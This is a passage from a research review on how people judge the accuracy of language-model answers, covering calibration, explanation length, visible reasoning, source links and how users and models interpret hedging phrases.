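| Model and questions | Accuracy, all | Accuracy, shown | Internal AUC, all | Internal AUC, shown |
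|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, *MMLU* | 63% | 55% | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| PaLM 2, *MMLU* | 51% | 50% | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| gpt-4o-mini, *TriviaQA* | 85% | 63% | 0.85 | 0.78 |

Suppose a user has learned from experience that the trivia model is right 85% of the time and, having no other information, rates every answer at 0.85. On the full sample of 5,000 questions, this user's ECE is 0. On the 336 questions in the experiment, it is 0.85 − 0.63 = 0.22, which is worse than the real participants' 0.165. The user is right about the model's overall accuracy but would appear overconfident in the experiment.

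The real participants may not have overestimated the trivia model. ECE can't be smaller than the difference between average confidence and accuracy, so their average rating was at most about 0.63 + 0.165, or 0.80. That is lower than the model's 85% accuracy on the full sample.

For the multiple-choice questions, the selection from *MMLU* explains much less of the participants' calibration error. A user who expected GPT-3.5 to match its full-set accuracy of 63% would have had an ECE of 0.08 on the questions shown, compared with the participants' 0.264. For PaLM 2, the corresponding figures are 0.01 and 0.291. But people learn how far to trust a chatbot from everyday requests, which are often easier than the university and professional examination questions in *MMLU*.

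A user who rated every answer at 0.80 would have an ECE of 0.25 for GPT-3.5, 0.30 for PaLM 2 and 0.17 for the short answers, close to the participants' figures of 0.264, 0.291 and 0.165. The calibration gap on short answers may be small simply because people trusted all three models about equally and the short answers were right more often. The match doesn't prove that people started with a fixed level of trust, and their AUCs show that they varied their ratings a little.

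This objection doesn't apply to the discrimination gap, because AUC doesn't depend on the overall level of the ratings or on the proportion of right answers, as long as the answers are of the same kind. The user who always says 0.85 knows how often the model is wrong but not which answers to check, so their AUC is 0.5 on both sets of trivia questions.

Two of the three models had a lower AUC on the questions shown to users than on the full sets, and PaLM 2's was only slightly higher. This suggests that sampling questions evenly did not exaggerate the gap by making the models' task easier. Users didn't rate the full sets, so the exact size of the gap in ordinary use is unknown.

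Experiment 1 also can't show whether the explanations contained almost no sign of the model's uncertainty or contained signs that readers missed. Telling these apart requires changing the explanations, as in Experiment 2.

The three models are also old. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 were right on about half of the questions shown, and current models would do far better. If people still gave average ratings of about 0.80 to a model that was right 95% of the time, they would be underconfident by 15 points. Better accuracy could therefore shrink or reverse users' overconfidence without making the remaining wrong answers easier to spot.

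### Learning from feedback

Participants did not learn during the task which answers were right, and they received the same payment however accurate their ratings were. People who use a model every day sometimes discover its mistakes and may have more to lose from them. More recent experiments have tested whether feedback makes a difference.

In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) had 200 people judge an AI's answers over 50 rounds. In each round, participants watched a one-second animation of coloured dots and saw which colour the AI had picked as most common, with a confidence figure. They judged whether the AI was right and immediately found out if it was. Each colour had the same number of dots, so participants could succeed only by learning what the AI's confidence figures meant. They earned one cent for each correct judgement.

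One group worked with an overconfident AI. These participants accepted 62% of its wrong answers in the first ten rounds and 19% in the last ten. Their overall accuracy rose from 55% to 87%. Groups with an underconfident or a neutral AI improved by similar amounts. In a fourth group, the AI was more likely to be right when it reported low confidence. Accuracy in that group rose from 42% to 69%, but 44% of its members did not reach 60% accuracy in the last 20 rounds.

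Li and Steyvers modelled how people convert the AI's reported confidence *c* into their own estimate *v* of the chance that it is right:

$$\log\frac{v}{1-v}=b+w\,\log\frac{c}{1-c}$$

*b* is the person's baseline trust, and *w* is how strongly they respond to the AI's confidence. After each round, the model adjusts both values in proportion to the difference between the outcome and the person's estimate. At the start, *b* averaged 0.60 and *w* averaged 0.69. A person with those values would treat a reported 50% as 65%, and a reported 20% as 41%. People therefore initially trusted the AI more than was justified by its reported confidence when that confidence was low.

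These results show that people can correct a misleading scale if they get prompt feedback, but not that they could close the discrimination gap in the same way. The AI's confidence figures were so informative that an ideal observer could have judged 97% of its answers correctly. Default explanations contain no such figure, and the readers in Experiment 1 found little in them that separated right answers from wrong ones. Feedback might teach those readers that the model is right 55% of the time, but it can't help them tell which answers are right if the text contains no signal of it.

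Feedback is also essential in conversations with language models. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people answer 30 questions about science, logic, probability and general facts, each with two options. Participants then discussed five of the questions with a model, for up to five minutes each, and could change their answers. The researchers told the model which answer to argue for. In the first four conversations, it always argued for the right answer with some participants and always for the wrong one with others. The fifth conversation tested how much participants then relied on the model.

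When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they relied on the helpful model 67% of the time and on the unhelpful one, which was always wrong, 21% of the time. Without that feedback, they had no way to discover that the unhelpful model was always wrong, and it persuaded them 48% of the time, compared with 38% for the helpful one.

Jones and colleagues also found that reliance on the models was usually high from the start and fell only when people saw evidence of mistakes, which fits the idea that users begin with fairly high trust. Earlier research on human advisers found that people can sometimes recognise a bad adviser without feedback, for instance when the adviser's guesses are much worse than their own. People in this study were unlikely to manage that, because students in a preliminary test got only 47% of the questions right, slightly fewer than they would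 have by guessing.

The situation was more extreme than reading an ordinary explanation, because the model's responses were aimed at persuading people. The experiments also measured whether people accepted the model's answer, and someone can accept an answer while giving it only a 55% chance of being right. The importance of feedback is still a serious problem for everyday use, since people often ask a model because they can't check the answer themselves.

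### Wrong advice and "I don't know"

A user who is unsure can accept the model's answer, reject it or decline to answer. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments, with 3,132 participants, on whether AI advice makes people less likely to decline. Participants answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. The researchers chose details that online text rarely mentions, and the model, Step 3.5 Flash, got them wrong almost every time.

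In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, while people who could ask the AI declined 6%. In a second experiment, which used saved replies to avoid technical failures, the figures were 44% and 3%.

The third experiment added confidence ratings, on a scale from 0 to 100, and financial incentives. Half of the participants earned $0.10 for each right answer, lost $0.10 for each wrong one and got nothing for declining.

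| | Declined to answer | Correct | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, no money | 17% | 28% | 29.6 |
| AI, no money | 1% | 10% | 75.9 |
| No AI, money | 21% | 33% | 37.7 |
| AI, money | 2% | 17% | 73.5 |

Without AI or money, average confidence was almost equal to accuracy. With AI, confidence was about 66 points too high. Participants rated confidence in their own answers, not the AI's, so this isn't quite user confidence as Steyvers and colleagues measured it. But when no money was involved, people with access to the AI consulted it on more than five of the six questions, so the two measures are probably close.

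Access to the AI also reduced the number of right answers. Across all the experiments that measured accuracy, people who were not playing for money got 27.5% of the questions right without AI and 9.2% with it. The AI therefore led people to give wrong answers to some questions they would have got right without it, as well as to guess at questions they would have declined to answer.

Financial incentives helped only a little. People consulted the AI slightly less often, on 4.9 questions instead of 5.4, and got more answers right, but they hardly ever declined to answer. When a wrong answer loses as much money as a right one earns, answering is worthwhile if the chance of being right is above 50%. People with AI believed their chance was over 70%, so they had no reason to decline. The averages in the table imply that they lost about 38 cents over the six questions, compared with about 8 cents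 for people without AI.

The last two experiments made the payments harder to ignore by repeating the rules with every question. With AI available, the share of questions that people declined rose from 2% to 8% in one experiment and from 1% to 7% in the other. Without AI, people in the paid groups declined about 40%. In the final experiment, the AI's answer appeared automatically, much as AI summaries now do in search engines. The effect was about as strong as when people had to ask for the answer.

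These experiments are open to the same objection as Experiment 1. The researchers had picked questions on which the chatbot would fail, but the participants didn't know that its advice was usually wrong, and someone whose chatbot is normally right would have had good reason to trust it. This weakens Marcoccia and colleagues' argument that relying on the advice can't have been sensible delegation because it was usually wrong. They acknowledge that nobody has tested whether advice that is usually correct reduces "I don't know" answers as much. When they tried the questions on newer models, including GPT-5.5, the models often answered correctly on all but the hardest one.

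The experiments show convincingly that a wrong answer from an AI can make people much more confident than they would have been alone, and that a small financial risk does not prevent this. Asking users for their confidence may also change the behaviour that researchers want to predict from it. In the experiment with confidence ratings, people with no AI and no money at stake declined 17% of the questions. In the next experiment, which had no ratings, a similar group declined 32%. Marcoccia and colleagues suspected that asking people for their confidence encourages them to guess.

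### Teaching people where a model fails

If most users get little feedback in daily use, training could provide it in advance. The survey by Liu and colleagues lists one such project, *Do you think GPT will be correct?*, in which Su and others set out to measure people's AI literacy and improve it through metacognition training. Its title is almost the same question that participants in Experiment 1 answered 40 times.

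In *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) studied the more specific approach of teaching users which types of question a model often gets wrong. Mozannar and colleagues had earlier taught people such patterns for GPT-3.5 on *MMLU* questions, but the participants' accuracy when working with the model did not improve.

One reason may be the choice of measure, since a person who correctly recognises that a model will probably fail on a question still gets it wrong if they can't answer it themselves. Stringham and colleagues therefore also tested how well people could predict whether the model would be right. The teaching improved these predictions, but the combined accuracy of people and model again showed no benefit. Participants in Experiment 1 faced the same difficulty, since they did worse than the model when they overruled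 it. Knowing that an answer is doubtful mainly helps people who can check it elsewhere or leave the question open.

Training that only makes people more cautious can leave them no better at judging when to trust a model. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024), 400 people answered logic questions from law school admission tests and estimated quantities from images, first on their own and again after receiving a model's advice. The researchers presented the advice in one of three ways designed to prevent over-reliance. All three reduced over-reliance, but they generally did not help people rely on the model when it was right and reject it when it was wrong. In some cases, people became more confident after making the wrong choice.

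Teaching users which types of question a model tends to get wrong could improve their discrimination, if the model's errors follow patterns simple enough to learn. Stringham and colleagues looked for types of question on which a model was wrong at least a third of the time. On a set of school mathematics problems, GPT-3.5 had five such types, which accounted for 37.6% of its errors. GPT-4o had only one, which accounted for 11.2%, so a user who learned it perfectly would still have no warning about the rest of GPT-4o's errors.

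## How explanations and their length raise user confidence

Experiment 1 showed that readers of default explanations could hardly tell right answers from wrong ones, but it did not show which features of the text they were responding to. In Experiment 2, Steyvers and colleagues varied how certain the explanation sounded and how long it was.

### Nine versions of each explanation

Each explanation opened with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", and came in one of three lengths. The prompt for long explanations did not mention length, while the prompt for short ones asked for as few words as possible. The shortest, a bare statement, gave only the answer and the level of certainty, as in "I am not sure that the answer is [A]".

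| Median words | Long | Short | Bare statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 115 | 34 | 9 |
| PaLM 2 | 64 | 24 | 9 |
| gpt-4o-mini | 95 | 24 | 9 |

Each participant saw a question only once, in one of its nine versions. Each question appeared about equally often in every version, so no version had easier questions than another.

More certain wording raised user confidence, and so did length. Steyvers and colleagues report the strength of the evidence as a Bayes factor, which compares how well two hypotheses predict the data:

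$$\mathrm{BF}=\frac{P(\text{data}\mid\text{length makes a difference})}{P(\text{data}\mid\text{length makes no difference})}$$

A Bayes factor of 25 means the data are 25 times more probable if there is a difference than if there is none. Someone who initially thought both hypotheses equally likely should then put the chance of a difference at 25/26, or about 96%. A factor below 1 favours no difference.

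| Comparison | Bayes factor | Chance of a difference, from even odds |
|---|---|---|
| User confidence, long against short | 25 | 96% |
| User confidence, short against bare | over 100 | over 99% |
| User AUC, long against bare | 0.23 | 19% |

Readers trusted an answer more when it came with a long explanation, but they were no better at telling whether it was right. The average AUC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for bare statements. The extra trust makes calibration worse on the multiple-choice questions, where users were already overconfident.

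The evidence on AUC is weaker than the evidence on confidence. Each person rated only about 13 answers at each length, so their AUCs are rough estimates. The researchers also assigned the certainty wording regardless of how likely the answer was to be right, so "I am sure" often introduced a doubtful answer. This would have pushed every AUC towards 0.5 and could have hidden a small benefit of the longer text. In Experiment 1, where the wording did not vary in this way, AUC was about 0.6.

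### Why longer explanations might convince people

Steyvers and colleagues suggest that participants processed the explanations shallowly, judging them by easily noticed features instead of by their arguments. Length could then serve as a cue to expertise, because people who know a subject usually have more to say.

In a 1984 experiment by the psychologists Petty and Cacioppo, students read either three or nine arguments for a new exam. Students the exam would not affect found nine arguments more persuasive than three, even when the arguments were weak. Those it would affect paid more attention to quality, and nine weak arguments persuaded them less than three did. If the same process applies to language models, the length effect should shrink when readers have a stake in the answer. Participants in Experiment 2 had little at stake, since their pay did not depend on their accuracy.

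A randomised trial of peer review by Goldberg and colleagues is a closer parallel. Readers rated longer reviews more highly even though the extra text added no information. Steyvers and colleagues also cite Oppenheimer's 2006 work on needlessly long words, but it is poor support because Oppenheimer found that such words make an author seem less intelligent.

Raters prefer long explanations, and RLHF may pass this preference on to models, which would explain why models write them. Readers may believe these explanations because they process them shallowly. Both could be true, and shallow processing may also be why raters prefer long replies.

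Experiment 2 can separate the effect of length from that of certainty wording, but not from that of content. A short explanation adds a reason to the bare statement, and a long one usually adds more reasons. It can be reasonable to trust an answer more because it comes with reasons, although the AUC figures suggest that the reasons did not help here.

The prompts also changed the arguments in the explanations. The low-certainty prompts asked the model to explain why it was *not* sure. For a physics question about two colliding carts, the short low-certainty explanation raised doubts about the correct answer, A, and concluded that D was correct. The long one began with doubts but concluded that A was correct. A reader who trusted A more after the long version would have been responding to its argument. To isolate the effect of length, researchers would have to lengthen an explanation with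 repetition while keeping its reasons the same. The experiment involved no training, so it can't test the suggestion about raters either.

### Whether having an explanation helps

If extra explanation adds trust without improving judgement, users might be better off without it. Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, tested this on fact-checking. They had 80 people, in five groups of 16, judge 20 claims each. Half of the claims were false, and their authors had written them to mislead. ChatGPT's explanations, based on Wikipedia passages, gave the right verdict on 78% of claims.

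| What people saw with the claim | Accuracy when ChatGPT was right | Accuracy when ChatGPT was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 49% |
| Ten Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Arguments for and against, by ChatGPT | 73% | 56% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |

Overall accuracy was 59% without help, 73% with the passages and 74% with ChatGPT's explanation. People took about one minute per claim with the explanation and two and a half with the passages. But when the explanation was wrong, they did worse than chance. They would have scored about 78% overall by always accepting ChatGPT's verdict, so reading its reasons did not help them improve on it.

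The table implies that explanations give higher average accuracy than passages if the model is right on more than about 70% of claims. Current models are often well above that, so showing explanations may be the better choice on average, even though it makes the remaining errors harder to catch. This assumes people would respond the same way to a more accurate model.

The explanation included ChatGPT's verdict, and no group saw the verdict alone, so most of the persuasive effect may have come from the verdict. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) separates the two by showing people a prediction first and an explanation afterwards. Average confidence was 3.66 before the prediction and 3.61 after it. The explanation then raised it to 3.81 without further improving accuracy.

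In the fact-checking experiment, however, people who read the Wikipedia passages were more confident in their judgements, both right and wrong, than people who read only ChatGPT's explanation. The passages averaged 188 words each, so this could be another effect of length, but original passages are also better evidence than a summary.

### Trust with and without a comparison

In *Why Would You Suggest That?*, Sharma, Siu and colleagues (2024) found that the effect of an explanation can depend on how researchers ask about trust. They asked 99 people to imagine being news reporters and judge headlines suggested by a model. Some suggestions came with no explanation, some with a genuine one and some with a deliberately false one.

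When people rated each reply separately, the type of explanation did not significantly affect their trust, even when the explanation was false. When they compared replies side by side, they preferred those with explanations but penalized false explanations. Users normally see one reply at a time, while raters in RLHF compare replies. Training could therefore reward explanations for an advantage that users would not notice.

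The ranking result is weakened by the reply used as the "no explanation" case, which opened by claiming that the model had thought carefully. Some participants said that this kind of claim made them trust it less. The separate ratings averaged nearly 4 out of 5, which left little room for explanations to raise them. Headlines also have no right answer, so the study measures general trust in an assistant rather than user confidence in a particular answer.

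### Sources and contradictions

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, compared the effects of explanations and source links. Each of 308 people answered eight yes-or-no style questions with the help of a fictional model called Theta, which was wrong half the time. When participants saw Theta's answer without an explanation or sources, they agreed more with wrong answers than with right ones, because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong.

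| Theta's reply | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong | Participants' overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| With explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| With sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| With both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

Explanations made users more likely to agree with the model's answers, whether those answers were right or wrong. Sources made users more likely to agree with right answers and less likely to agree with wrong ones. Adding an explanation to the sources cancelled most of the reduction in agreement with wrong answers.

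When Theta was wrong, participants' confidence in their own final answers rose from 4.92 out of 7 with Theta's answer alone to 5.47 with an explanation and 5.43 with sources. Sources made participants less likely to accept a wrong answer but did not reduce their confidence in their final answers.

Most participants (189 of 308) never clicked a link. When Theta was wrong, accuracy was 37% among those who clicked, 24% among those who had links but did not click them, and about 20% when there were no links. People who click may be more careful in general, so the links may not account for the whole difference. The sources in this experiment were real, relevant and mostly accurate, but *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) notes that citations can raise trust even when they do little to support the answer.

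Participants were also less likely to agree with a wrong explanation when it contradicted itself: 70% agreed, compared with 83% when it was consistent. For example, one of Theta's wrong replies said that more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil, then gave the figures as about 213 million out of 430 million, which is roughly half. Si and colleagues also found that when people rejected a wrong explanation, the most common reason was that it contradicted itself.

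Only three of Theta's 12 wrong explanations had contradictions, and the researchers had not planted them, so those three questions may have differed from the rest in other ways. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) reports that, in a later test, consistency affected secondary measures of reliance but not participants' accuracy. Contradictions are also a limited safeguard, because a model can write a wrong explanation that is consistent.

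### Newer tests of length, detail and fluency

In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) varied both detail and certainty, much as Experiment 2 did. Their 304 participants rated factual claims and opinions from 0 to 100, read an AI response and rated them again. Detailed responses, which contained more facts, citations and statistics, moved participants further towards the AI's position. There was no significant interaction between detail and certainty.

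Removing the hedge from a hedged response with little detail moved beliefs by a further 5.8 points, while keeping the hedge and adding detail moved them by 3.7. Extra detail therefore offset nearly two thirds of the hedge's effect. The AI's factual claims were always correct, so the experiment doesn't show whether detail makes people better or worse at spotting errors. As in Experiment 2, the longer responses also contained more information.

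Other studies found no effect. In *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), neither the length nor the readability of answers predicted how much users' confidence changed. But the study was not designed to vary length, and tailoring the answers to users made them only 21 words longer, compared with the 81-word difference between GPT-3.5's long and short explanations. *Show me the evidence* (2026) reports that the type of explanation had no effect on people's confidence in their fact-checking decisions (*p* = 0.65), but confidence was already high in every condition, at about 5.5 to 5.9 out of 7.

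The evidence on fluency and presentation is less precise. In *Trust Me on This*, Łajewska and Balog (2026) asked people which of two responses was more trustworthy, and many chose the lower-quality one when it was clearer, more detailed or easier to act on. Participants in *CRiDiT* (2026) said that structure, clarity and tone influenced how reliable a response seemed, even when its content was correct. One said bullet lists were better than text. Neither study isolates fluency from the other qualities of a response.

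### Showing the model's reasoning

Reasoning models can also show users the working they write before an answer. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested how this affects trust, using hard problems from an Indian engineering entrance examination. The participants had finished high school but could rarely solve the problems themselves. Each judged eight answers from DeepSeek-R1, four right and four wrong, and earned $0.25 for each correct judgement.

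| Shown with the answer | Accepted when right | Accepted when wrong | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 |
| Full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 |
| Summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 |
| Explanation in favour | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 |

In the table, full reasoning made people accept more right answers and left their acceptance of wrong ones unchanged, so it helped them tell the two apart as much as arguments for and against did. This doesn't support the sharp contrast drawn by Palod and colleagues, who conclude that visible reasoning persuades people whether or not the answer is right, and that only arguments for and against improve their judgement. With 25 people per group, each percentage is based on about 100 judgements. A difference between two groups must be at least about 14 points for chance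 to be an unlikely explanation, and most of the differences are smaller.

The results also suggest that what a text argues can affect trust more than its length does. People accepted fewer answers when shown arguments for and against (57%) than when shown a one-sided explanation (66%), although the two-sided arguments could run to 500 words in total, twice the limit for the one-sided explanation. Si and colleagues had found the same trade-off, with arguments on both sides reducing acceptance of wrong explanations but also of right ones. Even when paid for accuracy, people still accepted about half of the wrong answers.

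Visible reasoning helps readers catch errors only if they notice its flaws. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed 800 people a model's reasoning about a moral question and asked whether it contained an error. People reported an error in 69% of texts with a planted contradiction and 66% with an invented detail, but only 39% with a missing step. They also reported errors in 16% of texts with no planted error. Agreement with the model's verdict fell only slightly when a step was missing, from 4.21 to 4.00 out of 7. A more confident tone made people less likely to report errors but did not change how much they said they trusted the model.

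### What a designer can do

A designer can start by checking whether length predicts accuracy in the product. Comparisons between models are misleading for this. In *Legal Research Bench* (2026), models with longer answers tended to be more accurate, but GPT-5.5 came second with about 990 words per answer, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote about 2,320. Within a single model, longer responses can even be a bad sign. *Thinking in a Crowd* (2025) reports that a model's responses in thinking mode were longest when the prompt contained misleading information.

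*Agentic retrieval-augmented reasoning reshapes collective reliability under model variability* (2026) describes a suitable check of whether length indicates correctness, comparing the lengths of right and wrong answers from the same model under the same conditions. The designer can treat word count as a confidence score and compute its AUC. If the AUC is near 0.5, trusting longer answers does little to help users pick the right ones. If it is below 0.5, wrong answers tend to be longer, and users who trust length will favour them.

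The next step is to hold length constant across confidence levels. A model that explains its doubts may write more when it is unsure, and the extra text can raise user confidence and offset the hedge. A developer could set the same word limit for every level, then check the actual lengths, because models do not follow limits exactly. The amount of supporting detail should also stay similar, since the experiments have not separated the effect of detail from the effect of length.

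A system could exploit this bias by giving long explanations for answers with high internal confidence and bare statements for the rest. This could help users tell right answers from wrong ones, but it would remove the reasons from the answers that most need checking. Si and colleagues suggest a more useful approach, in which users see the explanation when the model is likely to be right and the original passages when it is likely to be wrong. They did not test this, and it depends on an internal confidence score with a good AUC. For doubtful answers with no suitable source, the system could give arguments for and against, though this would reduce users' trust in right answers somewhat.

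Developers can also separate length from quality in their preference data. Under the guidelines for *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a collection of human ratings, raters score verbosity on its own scale from 1 to 5, relative to what the prompt requires. Developers can use such scores to check whether a reward model favours long replies that are no better than short ones.

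## What hedging phrases mean to users and to models

A hedge such as "probably" is informative only if the writer and the reader attach similar probabilities to it. If a model writes "probably" when its internal confidence is 60%, and the user takes the word to mean 85%, the user overestimates the model's confidence by 25 points. Psychologists have studied this problem in communication between people since the 1960s, and their results suggest how well a model could convey its confidence with words alone.

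### How people read probability phrases

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate research for governments, gives each probability phrase in its reports an official meaning. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, tested whether readers understand the phrases that way. They showed 223 people sentences from the 2007 report and asked what probability its authors had intended. Some people saw a numerical range beside each phrase. The others saw only the words, though half of them could open a table of the official meanings.

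| Phrase | Official meaning | Median reading without a range | Median reading with a range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | above 90% | 86% | 90% |
| Likely | above 66% | 67% | 70% |
| Unlikely | below 33% | 33% | 24% |
| Very unlikely | below 10% | 33% | 17% |

Readers' answers varied widely around the medians. A quarter of the readers took "very likely" to mean less than 70%. When the text gave no ranges, 64% of people put at least one pair of phrases in the wrong order, for example by giving "likely" a higher number than "very likely". Budescu and colleagues describe an "illusion of communication", in which people assume everyone else understands a phrase as they do.

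The results for the two negative phrases may overstate the problem. The researchers reworded four sentences to balance the set, and three of these became double negatives, such as the claim that heat waves are very unlikely *not* to become more frequent. Anyone who missed the second negative would have given a high number.

The average probability people assign to a phrase is fairly stable across fields. *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health* (2021), a review of medical studies, reports an average of 84% for "very likely", close to the 86% for climate reports. Individual readings again varied widely. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* (2019) notes that each person tends to interpret a phrase consistently. For example, one reader may always take "likely" to mean at least 50%, and another at least 75%. A product could in principle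 learn how each user interprets these phrases, but some studies found that the same person's interpretation changes with context, such as how common the event is.

Numbers reduce the spread in how readers interpret hedging phrases if readers can't miss them. In *Verbal probabilities*, Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019) gave 924 people sentences from US intelligence reports, which have an official scale for these phrases. They measured the overlap between each reader's range for a phrase and the official range. For example, if the official range for "likely" is 55–80% and a reader answers 60–90%, the two ranges share 20 of the 35 points they cover together, an overlap of 57%.

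The average overlap was 32% with words alone and 66% with the official range in brackets after each phrase. A link to a table of meanings raised it only to 39%, and fewer than half of the people given the link clicked it. A chatbot company that explains its hedges on a help page should expect similar results. The order may matter too, since *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* (2019) cites evidence that readings vary less when the number comes before the words.

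These experiments measured what people thought the writer meant, not how confident they were in the claim themselves. A reader can understand that "very likely" means 90% and still doubt the claim. Hedges need shared meanings to work as intended, but shared meanings don't guarantee that users will believe the stated probability.

### How models read the same phrases

*Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans* (Belem, Kelly and colleagues, 2024) tested how 94 people and ten models turn 14 uncertainty phrases into probabilities. Each phrase appeared in a sentence about what someone believed, such as "Sonia believes it is unlikely it will rain today", and the people and models gave the probability from that person's point of view. The first set of statements was about things nobody could check, such as whether a stranger's boss has two pets.

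Each answer's score was the percentage of people who had given the same number for that phrase. People averaged 17.6%, GPT-4 24.4% and Gemini 25.4%. Always giving the most common human answer would have scored 27.6%. Seven of the ten models scored significantly higher than the average person.

The score favours anyone who always gives the most common answer, and the models' answers varied much less than people's, so this result doesn't mean that models understand the phrases better than people do. A model can predict the average reader's interpretation well and still understate how much readers differ. *An Evaluation of Estimative Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (Tang, Shen and Kejriwal, 2024) found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 matched people on some English phrases but not on others, and that models also diverged from people in Chinese contexts.

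Belem and colleagues then used general-knowledge statements, some true and some false, and found that the models mixed the speaker's belief with their own. What a speaker means by "likely" shouldn't depend on whether the statement is true, yet the six models that had matched people best gave numbers that were 7 points lower on average when it was false. For "possible", the difference reached 49.5 points. On another 400 statements about science, nine of the ten models showed a significant difference, ranging from about 6 to 17 points, while people showed a much smaller one.

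A model's beliefs about a claim can distort how it summarizes a source's confidence. Belem and colleagues asked ChatGPT for headlines for two passages, both of which called a finding "probable". ChatGPT wrote that scientists "conclude" in the headline about human causes of climate change, but mentioned only a "possible link" in the one about vaccination and autism. Many editors would welcome the second change, because the claim is false. But readers of the headlines can't tell that the two sources expressed the same confidence, and a model with outdated knowledge could weaken a correct finding in the same way.

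### Comparing wording with internal confidence

The same bias could affect research on hedging, because researchers often use a model to judge how confident a text sounds. Yona and colleagues' faithfulness measure uses Gemini Ultra to rate how decisive an answer sounds and to check which of the 20 further answers contradict it. Internal confidence is 1 minus the share of those 20 that contradict the answer, and faithfulness is 1 minus the absolute difference between decisiveness and internal confidence. The table shows the calculation for four answers with invented ratings.

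| Answer | Decisiveness | Contradicted by | Internal confidence | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "He was born in 1961." | 1.0 | 2 of 20 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| "He was born in 1961." | 1.0 | 12 of 20 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| "I think he was born in 1961, but I'm not sure." | 0.5 | 12 of 20 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| "I think he was born in 1961, but I'm not sure." | 0.5 | 2 of 20 | 0.9 | 0.6 |

A vaguer answer such as "in the 1960s" doesn't contradict "1961", so it counts as agreement. Measured internal confidence may therefore be too high for a model that gives vaguer answers when it is unsure.

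Yona and colleagues tested five models, and none hedged when given an ordinary prompt. When the prompt asked for hedges, the best balanced score was 0.70, compared with 0.5 for a model that always sounds certain. The models hedged some high-confidence answers and stated some low-confidence ones without a hedge.

Yona and colleagues checked the judge against people. Its internal-confidence scores correlated at 0.97 with scores based on the researchers' own labels for 100 examples, and the average decisiveness it assigned to each phrase generally matched human readings. But averages for each phrase don't show the bias that Belem and colleagues found. If the judge rates "I think" as less decisive whenever it would mark the answer wrong, a model that is too assertive about its doubtful answers could look more faithful than it is.

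In *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025) collected five human ratings for each of 10,000 sentences, most of them hedged, and trained a small model on the ratings to replace the judge. The small model's typical error against the average human rating was about 7 points on a 100-point scale, compared with about 17 for GPT-5 using the method of Yona and colleagues.

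The comparison favours the small model because it was trained on ratings from the same survey. Tao and colleagues also discarded ratings far from the average for the confidence level each sentence was written to express. This left only about a quarter of the 50,000 ratings and removed much of the disagreement between readers. The researchers acknowledge that "I believe the answer is apple" could reasonably mean 30% or 70% confidence, and suggest that future work predict a spread of readings for each sentence.

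They then tested whether models' wording separates right answers from wrong ones on *SimpleQA*, a set of hard factual questions. With an ordinary prompt, the AUC was 0.50 for GPT-5 and 0.62 for Claude Sonnet 4. Asking the models to hedge raised these to 0.53 and 0.82. They scored refusals as zero confidence, so part of the separation may come from refusals rather than hedging.

### Letting each model define its own phrases

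Faithfulness scores assume that a model uses hedging phrases with their usual human meaning. A model that uses them differently could score poorly and still be informative. If it wrote "perhaps" only when its internal confidence was near 0.9, a developer could translate the word for users. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, looked for consistent, model-specific meanings like this in 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 11 datasets.

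They define a phrase's marker internal confidence (MIC) as the model's average internal confidence in the sentences that contain the phrase:

$$\mathrm{MIC}(E)=\frac{1}{S}\sum_{i=1}^{S}\mathrm{conf}(s_i)$$

Here *E* is the phrase, and *s*₁ to *s*ₛ are the *S* sentences in which the model uses it on one dataset. Internal confidence again comes from checking repeated answers for contradictions. Sentences with no hedge form their own category. If a model writes "probably" in ten trivia answers, and its internal confidence is 0.9 in five and 0.6 in the other five, the MIC of "probably" is 0.75. The table extends this invented example to other phrases and a second task.

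| Phrase | MIC on trivia | MIC on medicine |
|---|---|---|
| No hedge | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| "Probably" | 0.75 | 0.58 |
| "I think" | 0.72 | 0.62 |
| "Possibly" | 0.70 | 0.55 |

If the model uses "probably" in the same way on new trivia questions, each sentence will be 0.15 away from the phrase's MIC. Across the 13 models, the average distance ranged from 0.08 to 0.16, which Liu and Cohan consider fairly stable. When they applied values from one dataset to another, it rose to between 0.12 and 0.29.

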